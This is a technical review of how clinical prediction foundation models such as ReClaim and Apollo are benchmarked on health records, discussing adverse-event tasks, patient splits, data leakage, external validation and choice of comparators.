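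The 66% in the foundation's headline matches 71.4 / 42.9 = 1.66, a ratio that compares different kinds of patients. The researchers also tested whether the markers help doctors choose a drug. Patients who received the drug their markers favoured did not have significantly better outcomes than patients who received the other one. A modest benefit is still possible, since a trial needs many more patients to detect a difference between two drugs' effects than to show that some patients do better than others. But on this evidence, the markers are more useful for predicting who will recover than for choosing a drug.

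Running a trial for each of 59 response tasks would be extremely expensive. Researchers can instead emulate one with existing records: they write down the trial they would like to run, start follow-up at the first prescription in every group, and adjust for differences between the groups. Ma and colleagues did this in the study of diabetes drugs described earlier, which compared GLP-1 receptor agonists, SGLT-2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors. They also repeated the matching with Delphi's representation in place of ReClaim's:

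| Drugs compared | Remaining bias, ordinary data only | With Delphi | With ReClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 and DPP-4 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| GLP-1 and SGLT-2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SGLT-2 and DPP-4 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Researchers usually express this kind of bias as the logarithm of a relative risk. On that scale, 0.16 means that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.17 (e^0.16), and 0.04 means a factor of about 1.04. Delphi's representation hardly helped and made one comparison worse, so adding a patient representation isn't enough by itself. ReClaim's representation also draws on drugs, procedures and spending, which may explain its advantage.

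The emulation can't replace a trial. Doctors may choose a drug based on information that insurance claims seldom contain, such as a patient's exact weight, and this could affect depression without affecting any of the outcomes used to measure bias. The comparison also estimates only each drug's average effect on psychiatric outcomes. To test whether a model can predict who benefits, developers would have to compare matched patients separately in the groups with high and low predicted benefit. Doctors would learn more about choosing treatments if a suite added these comparisons than if it added more drugs to the present template.

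### Adverse events

An adverse-event task replaces the good outcome with a harm. The index mentioned above gives AUROCs for nine of the 17 adverse-event tasks that Zhang and colleagues used:

| Task | Apollo's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes after corticosteroids | 0.866 |
| Type 2 diabetes after atypical antipsychotics | 0.841 |
| Angioedema on ACE inhibitors | 0.821 |
| Cardiomyopathy (heart muscle disease) after anthracyclines, a type of chemotherapy | 0.771 |
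| Major cardiovascular events on levothyroxine, in people with past heart failure | 0.712 |
| Low blood sugar on sulfonylureas, a type of diabetes drug | 0.693 |
| Major bleeding on oral anticoagulants | 0.675 |
| Overactive thyroid on amiodarone | 0.673 |
| Underactive thyroid on amiodarone | 0.638 |

The range is wide, and the two highest scores are for type 2 diabetes, which many people develop without taking either drug. Suppose 60 of 1,000 people develop diabetes after taking corticosteroids, compared with 45 of 1,000 similar people who never took them. The drug then accounts for only about 15 of the 60 cases. A model could get a high AUROC by predicting the diabetes that would have developed anyway, even if it had no information about who is sensitive to corticosteroids. Predicting who a drug will harm therefore requires a comparison with untreated people, as predicting benefit does.

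Many serious adverse events are rare. About 20 in 10,000 people on ACE inhibitors get angioedema. A model with an AUROC of 0.82 might rank half of these cases among the 1,000 people with the highest scores. If doctors avoided the drug for all 1,000, they would prevent at most ten cases, and the other 990 people would change treatment even though they would not have had angioedema. With so few cases, the AUROC estimate is also imprecise.

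Some adverse events are recorded only if someone tests for them. Guideline Central's *Atrial Fibrillation 2023 Update* recommends thyroid tests for people on amiodarone before treatment, after three to six months, and then every six months. Someone who misses these tests may have a thyroid problem but no code for it, so a model's AUROC can rise because it predicts who gets tested. A benchmark could report how many patients had the tests and whether the model also works among people whose doctors follow the schedule closely. This would be better than including only people with a later test, which wouldn't solve the problem because it selects patients by something that happens after the first dose.

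How researchers look for a harm can also change how common it seems. MIMS's *New model predicts cardiomyopathy risk in childhood cancer survivors* describes two groups of survivors followed for ten years. Researchers clinically identified cardiomyopathy in 2.2% of one group, while 1.3% of the other group reported having it. The groups consist of different people, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

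Clinical notes record some harms that never receive a code, but reading them by hand is slow. *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (VUMC News, 2026) describes how Vanderbilt researchers used language models to find the side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can cause many kinds of harm. GPT-4o did best of the three models they tested. Developers could use labels from notes to build tasks for more harms, but they would first have to check a sample of the labels against doctors' own readings.

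Developers also have to decide when to end follow-up for patients who stop the drug. Ending it on the day they stop, because they are no longer exposed, can miss adverse events, since doctors often stop a drug at the first signs of harm. For example, Specialist Pharmacy Service advises withdrawing amiodarone when blood tests point to an overactive thyroid. If follow-up ends at withdrawal and the diagnosis code is recorded a week later, the case won't be counted.

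Some drugs also continue to act after the last dose. According to Medscape's *Thyroid Dysfunction Induced by Amiodarone Therapy*, the body's iodine stores can remain raised for up to nine months after a patient stops amiodarone, so follow-up should continue at least that long. Nine months would be too long for a drug that leaves the body within days. The horizon should also suit the adverse event. GPnotebook notes that angioedema can appear after weeks or years on an ACE inhibitor, so a 90-day task would miss the later cases.

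Finally, a patient may have had the condition before taking the drug. Cleveland Clinic's *Study Shows Machine Learning's Potential to Predict Cancer Therapy-Related Cardiac Risk* describes 4,309 cancer patients, of whom 1,560 had a heart problem that the researchers classed as related to cancer therapy. Of these, 722 had heart disease before the therapy, so only 838 cases (54%) were new. Counting all 1,560 as adverse events would inflate the AUROC, as existing diabetes did in the onset task.

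Excluding everyone with an earlier diagnosis works for chronic conditions but can be a mistake for harms that recur. European Medical Journal's *Age, Allergies, Smoking Tied to Drug-Induced Angioedema* lists a previous episode of angioedema among the factors that may raise the risk of angioedema on ACE inhibitors. Excluding these patients would remove some of those who most need a warning. Developers can keep them and count only new episodes after the first dose, for example by requiring a separate emergency visit.

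## Setting test patients aside

Once each task has its labels, developers choose the test patients. Models usually do worse on test patients who are less similar to those in the training data. For example, ReClaim's mean AUROC is 75.57% on one held-out set and 67.89% on another.

### New patients, later years and other hospitals

| Test patients | What differs from the training data | What a good score supports |
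|---|---|---|
| New patients from the same hospitals and years | Only the people | The model works for people outside its training data |
| Patients in later years | Drugs, guidelines and codes may have changed | The model would have kept working for a while after training |
| Patients of other hospitals | The population, doctors' habits and local codes | Another hospital could consider using the model |
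| Patients with another kind of record | Which events enter the record at all | The predictions don't depend on one way of recording care |

A random split of one hospital system's patients is the easiest of these tests. If the records run from 1995 to 2025, the split puts patients from every year into both the training and test groups. Developers may then test a model on a prediction dated 2010 after training it on other patients' records from 2020, though no hospital could have had that model in 2010. The split tests whether the model works for patients it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't show how well the model will work at the hospital next year.

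For that, developers need temporal validation, which means testing on a later period than the training data covers. The score may also change because the later patients are different, for example older or sicker. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build medical prediction models, has a useful way to separate the two effects. Two of its 15 tasks share 49,291 test patients from a cancer registry. One task's training set has 183,334 patients from earlier years. The other task's training set has the same patients plus 49,291 more, presumably from the same period as the test patients. If a model does worse after training only on the earlier patients, the test patients can't be the reason, although the smaller training set could be.

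Some temporal tests also include people from the training data. *PORTER* (2026) presents a foundation model for hospital records and tests it on 74 tasks. It divides the admissions for these tasks by date, so a child could have one admission in the training data and a later one in the test. This is realistic because many patients return to the same hospital, but the score partly reflects how well the model does on patients whose earlier admissions it was trained on.

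External validation tests a model on patients from an institution or data source that contributed no training data. Developers can test the whole model unchanged, or they can keep the foundation model and fit a new linear probe on the outside hospital's own patients. The score with a new probe is usually higher because the probe can adjust to local differences. A large hospital may care more about that score, but a clinic without labelled data needs the score of the unchanged model.

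### Keeping test patients out of every earlier step

All of these tests can give inflated scores if information about the test patients gets into the model. A safe procedure looks like this:

1. Assign every patient to training, tuning or testing before pretraining, and keep all of a patient's records together.
2. Use only the training patients to build the vocabulary and to set cut-offs, such as the tenths for laboratory results.
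3. Pretrain on the training patients. For a temporal test, first delete everything after the cut-off date from their records.
4. Use the tuning patients for every choice between settings or versions of the model.
5. If the probes need labelled patients from outside the pretraining data, divide the held-out patients again, and use one part to train the probes and the other to test them.
6. Search for people who appear under more than one identifier, both within the data and at the outside hospitals.

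*Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) gives an example of the first step. It makes a separate prediction for each admission in MIMIC-IV, but it assigns 80% of patients to the training group and keeps each patient's admissions together. If it had instead assigned 80% of admissions to training at random, then for a test admission of a patient with five admissions, the probability that at least one of the other four was in the training data would be 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. One of the paper's tasks is to predict death in hospital. A patient with a later admission in the training data must have survived the test admission, so a model that had memorised the patient's history could get the answer from that history instead of predicting it.

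Ma and colleagues built ReClaim's clinical vocabulary only from codes in the training data. A code that occurs only among test patients therefore has no token, as would a new code in real use. With 118 million training records, this choice probably makes little difference, but it could matter for rare diseases in a small hospital's data.

The fourth step is easy to skip by accident. Ma and colleagues tried grouping ReClaim's events by day, week and month, and kept monthly grouping because it gave the best results on later tasks. Their summary of datasets lists a training corpus, two held-out groups and the outside records, but no tuning set, so it is unclear which patients they used for this comparison. If they used the held-out patients, the main score is slightly too high. The increase would be very small with three options and a million people, but could be large if a team chose among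 hundreds of options using a small test set.

A probe may do worse on new patients if it is trained on patients from the foundation model's pretraining data. The model may have partly memorised those patients' records, and so represent them a little differently from new patients. This lowers the score rather than inflating it, but some developers avoid it by training their probes on held-out patients, who then can't be used for testing.

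To guard against contamination in *FoMoH*, Pang and colleagues trained all six foundation models from scratch on Columbia's records, so they knew exactly which patients each model had been trained on. They used the same split throughout, with 60% of patients for training, 10% for tuning both the foundation models and the probes, and 30% for testing. They also checked for overlap by hand and with software.

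### People with more than one record

A split by patient works only if identifiers and people match one to one. ReClaim's data come from three insurance databases. Ma and colleagues could link some people across the commercial and Medicare databases, but the Medicaid database has its own identifiers. They removed people with both Medicaid and Medicare to prevent leakage. However, someone who loses a job and moves from commercial insurance to Medicaid may still appear as two people.

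If one of those two records is in the test set, the other is almost certainly in the training data, because the training corpus contains 98.3% of the records (118.1 million of 120.1 million). The effect on the AUROC is probably small, because the two records cover different periods and contain no names, so the model would have to link them through details such as birth year, region and chronic diseases. But we don't know how many people this affects.

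Duplicate patients can also weaken external validation. ReClaim's training data cover insured people across the United States, and some of them have probably been treated at Stanford or Yale, where the team ran its external tests. Two institutions can look for shared patients without exchanging names by encoding names and birth dates with the same secret key and comparing the results. If names are no longer available, they can match records on sex, birth year and the dates of unusual procedures. They can then report the AUROC with and without the likely matches.

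### Apollo's 1.4 million patients

Zhang and colleagues tested Apollo on 1.4 million of their 7.2 million patients, or 19%. They may have chosen these patients at random, since the share is close to the common 80/20 split between training and testing, but the preprint's abstract gives only the size of the held-out set. A random split would support weaker claims than a split by date, because Apollo's records span more than three decades and many of the test predictions would come from years well before the end of the training data.

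The abstract also doesn't specify which patients the team used to train the probes. It describes the 322 tasks as coming from the held-out set, so the team may have divided those 1.4 million patients again. If they used 70% to train probes, 420,000 would be left for testing, and each task would include only the eligible ones. A task can be much smaller than the held-out set. In *FoMoH*, Pang and colleagues set aside 30% of about 5.3 million patients for testing, or 1.6 million, but used at most 50,000 test records per task.

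The abstract mentions no test on later years or outside Apollo's own hospital system. *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2026), a review of the preprint by pathologists in CAP Today, describes external validation as an important open question and notes that other institutions have different laboratory procedures, slide scanners, reporting habits and patients. These differences could matter more for Apollo than for a model that uses only codes, because Apollo also uses images and text.

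The review mentions that Apollo predicts death from melanoma with an AUROC of 0.87. All 1.4 million held-out patients come from the hospital system that supplied the training data, so the present evidence supports that figure only for patients of that system. Apollo may do just as well elsewhere, but the held-out set can't show whether it does, despite its size.

### ReClaim on four test sets

ReClaim's evaluation gives better evidence on this question because Ma and colleagues tested the same model in four settings. Before pretraining, they set aside two separate groups of a million people, one for predicting diseases and spending and the other for the drug comparison. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records from the pretraining data, so they could use all of the first group for testing.

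The training data end in December 2022. For the temporal test, the model received the same held-out people's records from before 2023 and predicted their diagnoses from January 2023 on. The outside tests used 5,845 patients from Stanford's EHRSHOT data and 113,590 patients from Yale New Haven Health, which has five hospitals. Ma and colleagues did not retrain the model for these outside tests. They converted the hospital records into the claims format and marked all prices as missing, because hospital records don't contain them.

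The table gives the mean AUROCs of ReClaim and two comparison models: Delphi, which the team retrained on the claims data, and boosted trees built with LightGBM.

| Test set | Diseases | ReClaim | Delphi | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out people, up to 2022 | 1,208 | 75.57% | 69.36% | 66.34% |
| The same group, from 2023 | 1,131 | 67.89% | 62.97% | 50.44% |
| EHRSHOT (Stanford) | 1,024 | 72.64% | 69.03% | 64.72% |
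| Yale New Haven Health | 1,149 | 69.70% | 67.69% | 63.83% |

Each row covers a different number of diseases, so we can't simply subtract one mean from another. An invented example with three diseases shows what could go wrong:

| Disease | AUROC at home | AUROC at an outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 82% |
| B | 75% | 72% |
| C | 62% | No cases |
| **Mean** | **74%** | **77%** |

The model's mean score is three points higher at the outside hospital, even though it did three points worse there on both diseases that could be tested, A and B. Comparing the hospitals on only A and B correctly shows the three-point drop.

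Ma and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the two outside sites. ReClaim's AUROC was 2.78 points lower than in the claims data on the 1,024 diseases in the EHRSHOT test, and 5.87 points lower on the 1,149 diseases in the Yale test. Subtracting the overall means would have given gaps of 2.93 and 5.87 points, so the missing diseases made little difference here.

For the later years, we have only the overall means, which differ by 7.68 points. If the 1,131 diseases are all among the original 1,208, then 77 are missing, which could affect this difference. The fall on the other diseases would be 8.4 points if those 77 had a mean AUROC of 65% in the earlier test and 7.0 points if they had a mean of 85%, so it is substantial either way.

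### Possible reasons for the lower scores

ReClaim lost more on later claims than on hospital records, perhaps partly because the temporal test requires predictions further ahead. The claims data end in September 2024 at the latest, and a diagnosis in that month comes at least 20 months after the last information the model received, compared with a minimum of 12 months in the earlier test. ReClaim's mean AUROC falls by about 0.3 points per month as the minimum gap grows from 12 to 60 months, so the longer gap would explain less than three points of the fall even if every diagnosis in the temporal test had come in the final month.

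The patients also differ somewhat, because the temporal test includes only those with enough history before 2023 and follow-up afterwards. The rest may reflect real changes in medicine and coding. For example, doctors now prescribe the new weight-loss drugs to many more people, so a prescription may indicate a different kind of patient than it did in most of the training data.

For the outside sites, Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons. Diseases are more common among hospital patients than among insured people in general, and hospital records differ from claims in their codes and timing. Across 1,013 shared diseases, the median ratio of hospital prevalence to claims prevalence was 2.95 for EHRSHOT and 1.49 for Yale.

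The AUROC may have fallen partly because hospital patients without a given disease are often ill with something else, which makes them harder to tell apart from future cases than healthy people are. Higher prevalence can't lower the AUROC by itself, because the AUROC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. EHRSHOT also had the larger increase in prevalence but the smaller fall in AUROC.

Missing prices could also explain part of the fall. ReClaim's lead over Delphi, which uses only diagnoses and basic facts such as age and sex, was smaller in every test away from the original data:

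| Test set | Lead over Delphi | Diseases on which ReClaim beat Delphi | Lead over LightGBM | Diseases on which ReClaim beat LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out people, up to 2022 | 6.21 points | 92.0% | 9.23 points | 79.9% |
| The same group, from 2023 | 4.93 points | 77.0% | 17.46 points | 95.8% |
| EHRSHOT (Stanford) | 3.61 points | 72.9% | 7.92 points | 64.7% |
| Yale New Haven Health | 2.02 points | 62.9% | 5.88 points | 59.3% |

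Some of ReClaim's advantage in claims data probably comes from procedures, drugs and prices, which hospitals record differently or not at all. Ma and colleagues could test this by hiding the prices and measuring how much the AUROC falls. Still, ReClaim had the highest mean in all four tests, which is good evidence that its advantage over Delphi isn't limited to one dataset or period.

The main results don't include a test on later years at another hospital. A hospital that adopted the model now would face both changes at once, so its results could be worse than any of the four means.

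### Why LightGBM fell to chance

LightGBM's result on the later data is very strange. Ma and colleagues trained a separate LightGBM model for each disease, using counts of the codes in the records of five million people. The mean AUROC was 66.34% up to 2022 but 50.44% from 2023, almost exactly what random guessing would give. They take the larger gap as evidence that pretraining makes risk estimates more robust over time.

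Changes in medicine seem unlikely to have made the code counts useless. ReClaim and Delphi fell by only 7.68 and 6.39 points on the same test, and LightGBM kept a mean AUROC of about 64% at Stanford and Yale, where the records differ from its training data much more than later claims do.

To forecast spending, the team trained another LightGBM model on code counts and the previous year's spending. The share of the variation in spending that it explained rose from 28% to 34% on the later data. Most of the model's accuracy may come from past spending, so this isn't a perfect comparison, but the result makes it even less likely that counts from before 2023 had suddenly lost their predictive value.

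Rare diseases don't explain the collapse either. For the 437 rarest diseases, ReClaim's lead over LightGBM was 16.87 points in the earlier test and 19.42 in the later one. From these figures and the overall leads, we can calculate the lead on the more common diseases:

- up to 2022: (1,208 × 9.23 − 437 × 16.87) / 771 = 4.9 points
- from 2023: (1,131 × 17.46 − 437 × 19.42) / 694 = 16.2 points

The lead more than tripled on the diseases for which LightGBM had the most training cases.

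Alternatively, the LightGBM models may have relied on a side effect of how the team chose cases and controls, such as a difference in record length, and this difference may have been smaller in the temporal test. Losing such a shortcut would lower the AUROC, but probably not to 50%, because earlier diagnoses help predict later ones.

An error in preparing the data would explain the result better than the other explanations do, though there is no direct evidence of one. If the counts reached the models in the wrong order, or were mostly empty, the predictions would be almost unrelated to the outcomes, and the mean AUROC would be close to 50%.

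The team could check by training LightGBM on data up to 2020 and testing it separately on 2021 and 2022. If medicine is changing, the AUROC should fall gradually. They could also run the code for the temporal test with an earlier cut-off date, such as the end of 2020. If the AUROC is again about 50%, the problem is in the code or the design of the test.

Until someone explains the result, the 17.46-point lead over LightGBM is not a reliable measure of ReClaim's advantage. The lead would have stayed at 9.23 points if LightGBM had lost as much as ReClaim did, and would have been 7.9 points if it had lost as much as Delphi did. So about half of the lead on later data may come from whatever caused LightGBM's larger loss. ReClaim's 4.93-point lead over Delphi is more informative.

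### Other models away from their home data

Stanford's model CLMBR also did less well on data from outside the hospital system it was trained on. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* compared it with GTE-Qwen2-7B, a general language model that takes a written version of the record as input. The comparison used 15 tasks on EHRSHOT, which comes from the same hospital system as CLMBR's training data, and 25 tasks on 387,464 people from UK Biobank. The UK Biobank tasks were to predict death, hospital admission and the onset of 23 diseases. In both datasets, new classifiers were fitted on local patients. The table gives the mean AUROC across groups of tasks.

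| Model | EHRSHOT | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| CLMBR | 76.9% | 70.9% |
| GTE-Qwen2-7B | 75.5% | 73.6% |
| Boosted trees on code counts | 71.9% | 69.0% |

On EHRSHOT, which comes from the same health system as CLMBR's training data, CLMBR scored 1.4 points higher than the language model, though their 95% intervals overlap. On UK Biobank it scored 2.7 points lower, and the intervals do not overlap. Its lead over boosted trees shrank from 5.0 points on EHRSHOT to 1.9 on UK Biobank.

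The tasks also changed, so the fall from 76.9% to 70.9% doesn't measure how much CLMBR's scores dropped because of the move to UK Biobank. EHRSHOT includes laboratory results and chest X-rays, which the UK Biobank tasks do not. But the order of the two models still reverses on the two kinds of task that both datasets share, hospital outcomes and new diagnoses. On these tasks, CLMBR leads by 2.2 points on EHRSHOT, and the language model leads by 1.8 on UK Biobank. Most of this reversal comes from hospital outcomes. On new diagnoses, the language model already led by 0.9 points on EHRSHOT, and it leads by 2.0 on UK Biobank.

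CLMBR's fixed vocabulary is a likely cause. Many UK Biobank codes had no counterpart in it, even after the team matched as many as they could, so CLMBR never received the information in those codes. The language model takes a text description of each code as input, so British codes are as easy to include as American ones.

Pang and colleagues ran a more direct test at Columbia, comparing two versions of Mamba, a kind of neural network, one trained on Stanford's records and the other on Columbia's. They fitted new probes for both versions on Columbia patients. Among eight entries ranked by AUROC on each of the 14 tasks, the Columbia version had an average rank of 3.79 and the Stanford version 7.64, the worst of the eight. The difference was smaller when the probes were trained on very little data (5.14 and 6.07).

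The Stanford version did worse than conventional models on some diseases, including osteoporosis. Pang and colleagues again point to codes that the model couldn't recognise and differences between the patients. They also wanted to test Stanford's version of MOTOR, which is free to download, but couldn't because they lacked information about the units of its laboratory results.

These results suggest that a hospital shouldn't expect a model's published score to hold for its own patients, even if the hospital fits its own probes. The size of the drop in score also seems to depend on the model's inputs, so ReClaim's drops of 2.78 and 5.87 points can't be used to predict Apollo's.

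### What large internal test sets are good for

Outside datasets are often small, which limits what developers can learn from them. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000. We would expect 140 cases among Apollo's 1.4 million held-out patients and 11 among the Yale patients in ReClaim's test. There would probably be none among the 5,845 EHRSHOT patients.

Even when a disease occurs in a small dataset, the estimate of how well a model predicts it can be very uncertain. For half of the 1,013 shared diseases, EHRSHOT has about 22 patients or fewer with the diagnosis. The mean over all these diseases can still be fairly precise, but a large internal test is often the only way to find out whether a model works for a rare disease.

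The same is true of subgroups. If a tenth of the 140 people with the rare disease are under 40, there are 14 such cases in Apollo's held-out set and about one at Yale. ReClaim's held-out set of a million people was large enough to reveal that its AUROC is much lower for people in their nineties. Developers who find such a weakness before outside testing can make sure that the outside data include enough of these patients.

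A large hospital system can also make its internal test more demanding. Apollo's data come from a network with several sites, so Zhang and colleagues could leave all patients of one hospital out of pretraining, along with everything recorded in the last two years. They could then report results on the same 261 prognosis tasks for that hospital, for those two years and for both combined. The sites probably share software, codes and many doctors, so the results would likely be better than at an unrelated hospital. But a large drop in performance within the network would be a clear warning, and it would be much easier to discover than a failure at another institution.

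## Choosing what to compare the model with

Apollo predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with an AUROC of 0.77, which is only slightly better than the 0.755 that age and sex alone give for the same patients. Each comparator tests something different about a model, and the table lists them roughly in order of how much a win over them shows.

| Comparator | What a clear win over it shows |
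|---|---|
| Age and sex | The model gets useful information from the rest of the record |
| A few known risk factors | The model adds to what a doctor would check first |
| A published clinical risk score | The model could improve on a tool that doctors already have |
| A well-tuned count-based model | Counting the codes in the record isn't enough |
| A network trained only on the task | Pretraining helps |
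| Another foundation model | The new design or training data is better than the old |

All of them have to predict the same outcome for the same patients at the same prediction time.

### Age and sex

The earlier example of people in their thirties and sixties showed that age can raise the AUROC of a task. How much it does so depends on how widely the ages in the test group vary. Suppose the risk of a rare disease doubles with every ten years of age, and the ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s years. Then the AUROC of age alone is

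AUROC = Φ(0.049 × s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If most people are between 40 and 60 (s = 5), the AUROC is 0.60. If the group runs from children to people in their nineties (s = 20), it is 0.84, although the disease depends on age in exactly the same way.

In a small test group, basic facts about patients can even predict an outcome almost perfectly. *BCG-FM* (2026) presents a foundation model for signals from a heart sensor. In one outside test with 85 people, basic facts such as age predicted atrial fibrillation with an AUROC of 0.994, which left almost no room for the model to improve the prediction. For heart failure in the same dataset, those facts had an AUROC of only 0.645, compared with 0.841 for the model.

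The table gives some of Apollo's results. The first two rows are rounded scores reported for Apollo, and Wizwand's overview confirms only the 0.88. The last four rows come from Wizwand's page *Acute Myocardial Infarction Onset Prediction on MGB-7M (test)* and its pages on progression from high blood pressure to heart failure, atrial fibrillation and aortic stenosis.

| Task | Apollo | Age and sex | Apollo's lead |
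|---|---|---|---|
| New type 2 diabetes | 0.85 | 0.61 | 24 points |
| New heart failure | 0.88 | 0.77 | 11 points |
| Heart attack within one year | 0.817 | 0.675 | 14.2 points |
| Heart failure within five years, in people with high blood pressure | 0.856 | 0.755 | 10.1 points |
| Atrial fibrillation within five years | 0.771 | 0.755 | 1.6 points |
| Aortic stenosis within five years | 0.792 | 0.777 | 1.5 points |

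Apollo improves a great deal on age and sex for heart attacks, but hardly at all for aortic stenosis and atrial fibrillation. Apollo's column alone doesn't show this difference, because its AUROC for aortic stenosis is higher than for atrial fibrillation and only slightly lower than for heart attacks. A suite's mean AUROC mixes these cases, so developers should also report the improvement over age and sex for every task.

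Apollo may predict better than its small leads suggest. Wizwand also lists the C-index, which resembles the AUROC but includes patients whose follow-up ends early and gives credit for ranking patients who develop the disease sooner above those who develop it later. Apollo's C-index is 5.8 points higher than the age-and-sex baseline's for atrial fibrillation and 4.6 points higher for aortic stenosis.

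The only other comparator on the four pages is "Last Progress", which seems to be a model that uses only the latest progress note. It does better than age and sex for heart attacks (0.715) but much worse for atrial fibrillation (0.669) and aortic stenosis (0.657), so beating it on those two tasks means very little. These results show that Apollo uses more than age and sex, but because none of the four pages lists a count-based model, they don't show that a foundation model is needed to do so.

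ReClaim's test matches people by age and sex, so a model using only those two facts would get an AUROC not far above 0.5. ReClaim's 0.76 is therefore more impressive than Apollo's 0.77 for atrial fibrillation.

### Known risk factors and clinical scores

Apollo's large lead on diabetes is less surprising given that the comparator uses only age and sex. Hospital records also contain weight and blood sugar, which doctors use to judge whether someone will develop diabetes. A comparator with those two numbers would be much harder to beat.

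In *It's Time for Primary Prevention in Medicine*, Topol describes Delphi as equal to or slightly better than the best single-disease models for dementia and heart disease. Diagnostics World News (2025) quotes a similar verdict comparing it with single-disease risk scores in general. But for type 2 diabetes, Delphi did worse than a single blood test, haemoglobin A1c, which an average over a thousand diseases would not show.

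A published risk score combines several such factors in a fixed formula. FINDRISC, for example, is a Finnish score for the ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes in people aged 35 to 64. According to *Prediction of type 2 diabetes mellitus onset using logistic regression-based scorecards*, it uses sex, age, body mass index, use of blood pressure drugs, past high blood sugar, physical activity, fruit and vegetable intake, and family history.

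A comparison can easily be unfair to a score like FINDRISC. The score uses how often a patient eats vegetables, which few hospital records include. If developers fill every gap with the same answer, FINDRISC will do worse than it would in a clinic, where a nurse can ask the patient. Developers could instead test it only on patients with complete answers, or refit its weights using the factors that the records contain. Refitting gives a stronger comparator, but the result is no longer the score that doctors use.

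Developers also can't compare their model with another by using an AUROC from a different study. ConsultantLive's *Machine learning model predicts type 2 diabetes risk* describes a model built only for diabetes, using routine data on 3.4 million adults at Kaiser Permanente in California. Its AUROC was 0.886 in the training data, higher than Apollo's 0.85. But the Kaiser patients were aged 18 to 70, with a median age of 39, and a different age distribution could explain the whole gap. To find out which model is better, developers would have to run both on the same patients.

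### Strong count-based models

A count-based model counts the events within each period and ignores their order. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version on EHRSHOT (they are a different team from the Gao and colleagues who studied repeated codes). They sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 groups and counted each group twice, once for the year before the prediction time and once for everything earlier, which gives 776 numbers per patient.

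For the invented woman from the start of the report, with a prediction time of 4 June 2019, 774 of these numbers would be zero. The other two would each be 1, for the diagnosis of high blood pressure in 2016 and the lisinopril order on the same day. Her blood sugar result and electrocardiogram wouldn't count.

The team gave these numbers to LightGBM and to TabPFN, a foundation model for tables of any kind. They compared the results with Stanford's CLMBR and with a pipeline in which a language model summarises the record and a second model predicts from the summary. They used only one label per patient, either the earliest or the latest, so that patients with many visits wouldn't dominate. The table shows how many tasks each approach won.

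| Approach | AUROC, earliest labels | PR-AUC, earliest labels | AUROC, latest labels | PR-AUC, latest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Language-model pipeline | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| CLMBR | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The eight outcomes don't include coeliac disease, on which CLMBR did worst in the earlier comparison, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain its poor results. If the three approaches were equally good and the tasks independent, CLMBR would win none of the eight about 4% of the time ((2/3)⁸). The five-to-three split between the other two approaches is much weaker evidence that one is better than the other. Counting wins ignores how large each win was, and using the earliest label gives every model a shorter history, which could hurt CLMBR most.

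Gao and colleagues found that the five features LightGBM relied on most all came from the most recent year. This may explain why such crude features work. If recent events matter most, a model loses little by ignoring the order of older ones.

Pollet and McDermott tested a far larger count-based model in their comparison of 12 methods. The program MEDS-Tab summarises every code in the data in many ways and over many periods. For a potassium test, the features could include the number of tests in the past week and the highest value in the past month. This produced 5,983,579 features for MIMIC-IV and 1,103,767 for NWICU, about 40 per code in each dataset. Nearly all are zero for any one patient, and boosted trees select the useful ones.

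The table gives mean AUROCs for five of the 12 methods. The last column gives the average computing time per task for eight of the random tasks in MIMIC-IV, with the time for shared steps such as pretraining divided among the eight.

| Method | MIMIC-IV, random | MIMIC-IV, clinical | NWICU, random | NWICU, clinical | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, millions of features | 0.951 | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.818 | 28.1 |
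| MEDS-EIC-AR, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.797 | 2.0 |
| MOTOR, fine-tuned | 0.951 | 0.832 | 0.798 | 0.723 | 66.0 |
| Boosted trees, small set of chosen measurements | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.003 |
| Logistic regression, millions of features | 0.830 | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.595 | 10.9 |

The trees with millions of features ranked first in all four settings. On the random tasks in MIMIC-IV they effectively tied with MOTOR, which had the same mean to four decimal places and did better on seven of the ten tasks. Their lead is clearer on the clinical tasks, where they had the highest AUROC of all 12 methods on 18 of 20. The trees with a small set of measurements did best on the other two, acute kidney injury and low platelets in NWICU.

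Across all 40 tasks, MEDS-EIC-AR scores 4.5 points higher than the small trees and 1.9 points lower than the wide trees. A team that tested it only against the small trees could truthfully report that a pretrained network beats boosted trees. Logistic regression would be even easier to beat, although it used the same millions of features as the wide trees. So "better than a count-based model" is meaningful only if we know which features and learning method the count-based model used. Pollet and McDermott cite an earlier reproduction study by Johnson and colleagues, in which networks' reported gains over boosted trees often reversed.

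These results are limited evidence about Apollo or ReClaim, because most of the tasks involve predicting outcomes for hospital patients only hours or weeks ahead. Pretraining could help more when a model must predict cancer from ten years of clinic visits.

### Networks trained for one task

Developers can measure what pretraining adds by training the same network with and without it. Pollet and McDermott did this with MEDS-EIC-AR. In MIMIC-IV, pretraining raised the mean AUROC by 1.4 points on the random tasks and 2.1 points on the clinical tasks. In the much smaller NWICU, it raised the mean AUROC by 5.1 points on the random tasks and 5.6 points on the clinical tasks. The average gain was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 4.5.

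Apollo's reported AUROC for cancer progression is 0.735, compared with 0.71 using structured data alone and 0.626 for a task-specific model. Images and text therefore seem to add 2.5 points, while the whole approach adds 10.9 points over the task-specific model, about three times the average gain from pretraining in Pollet and McDermott's test.

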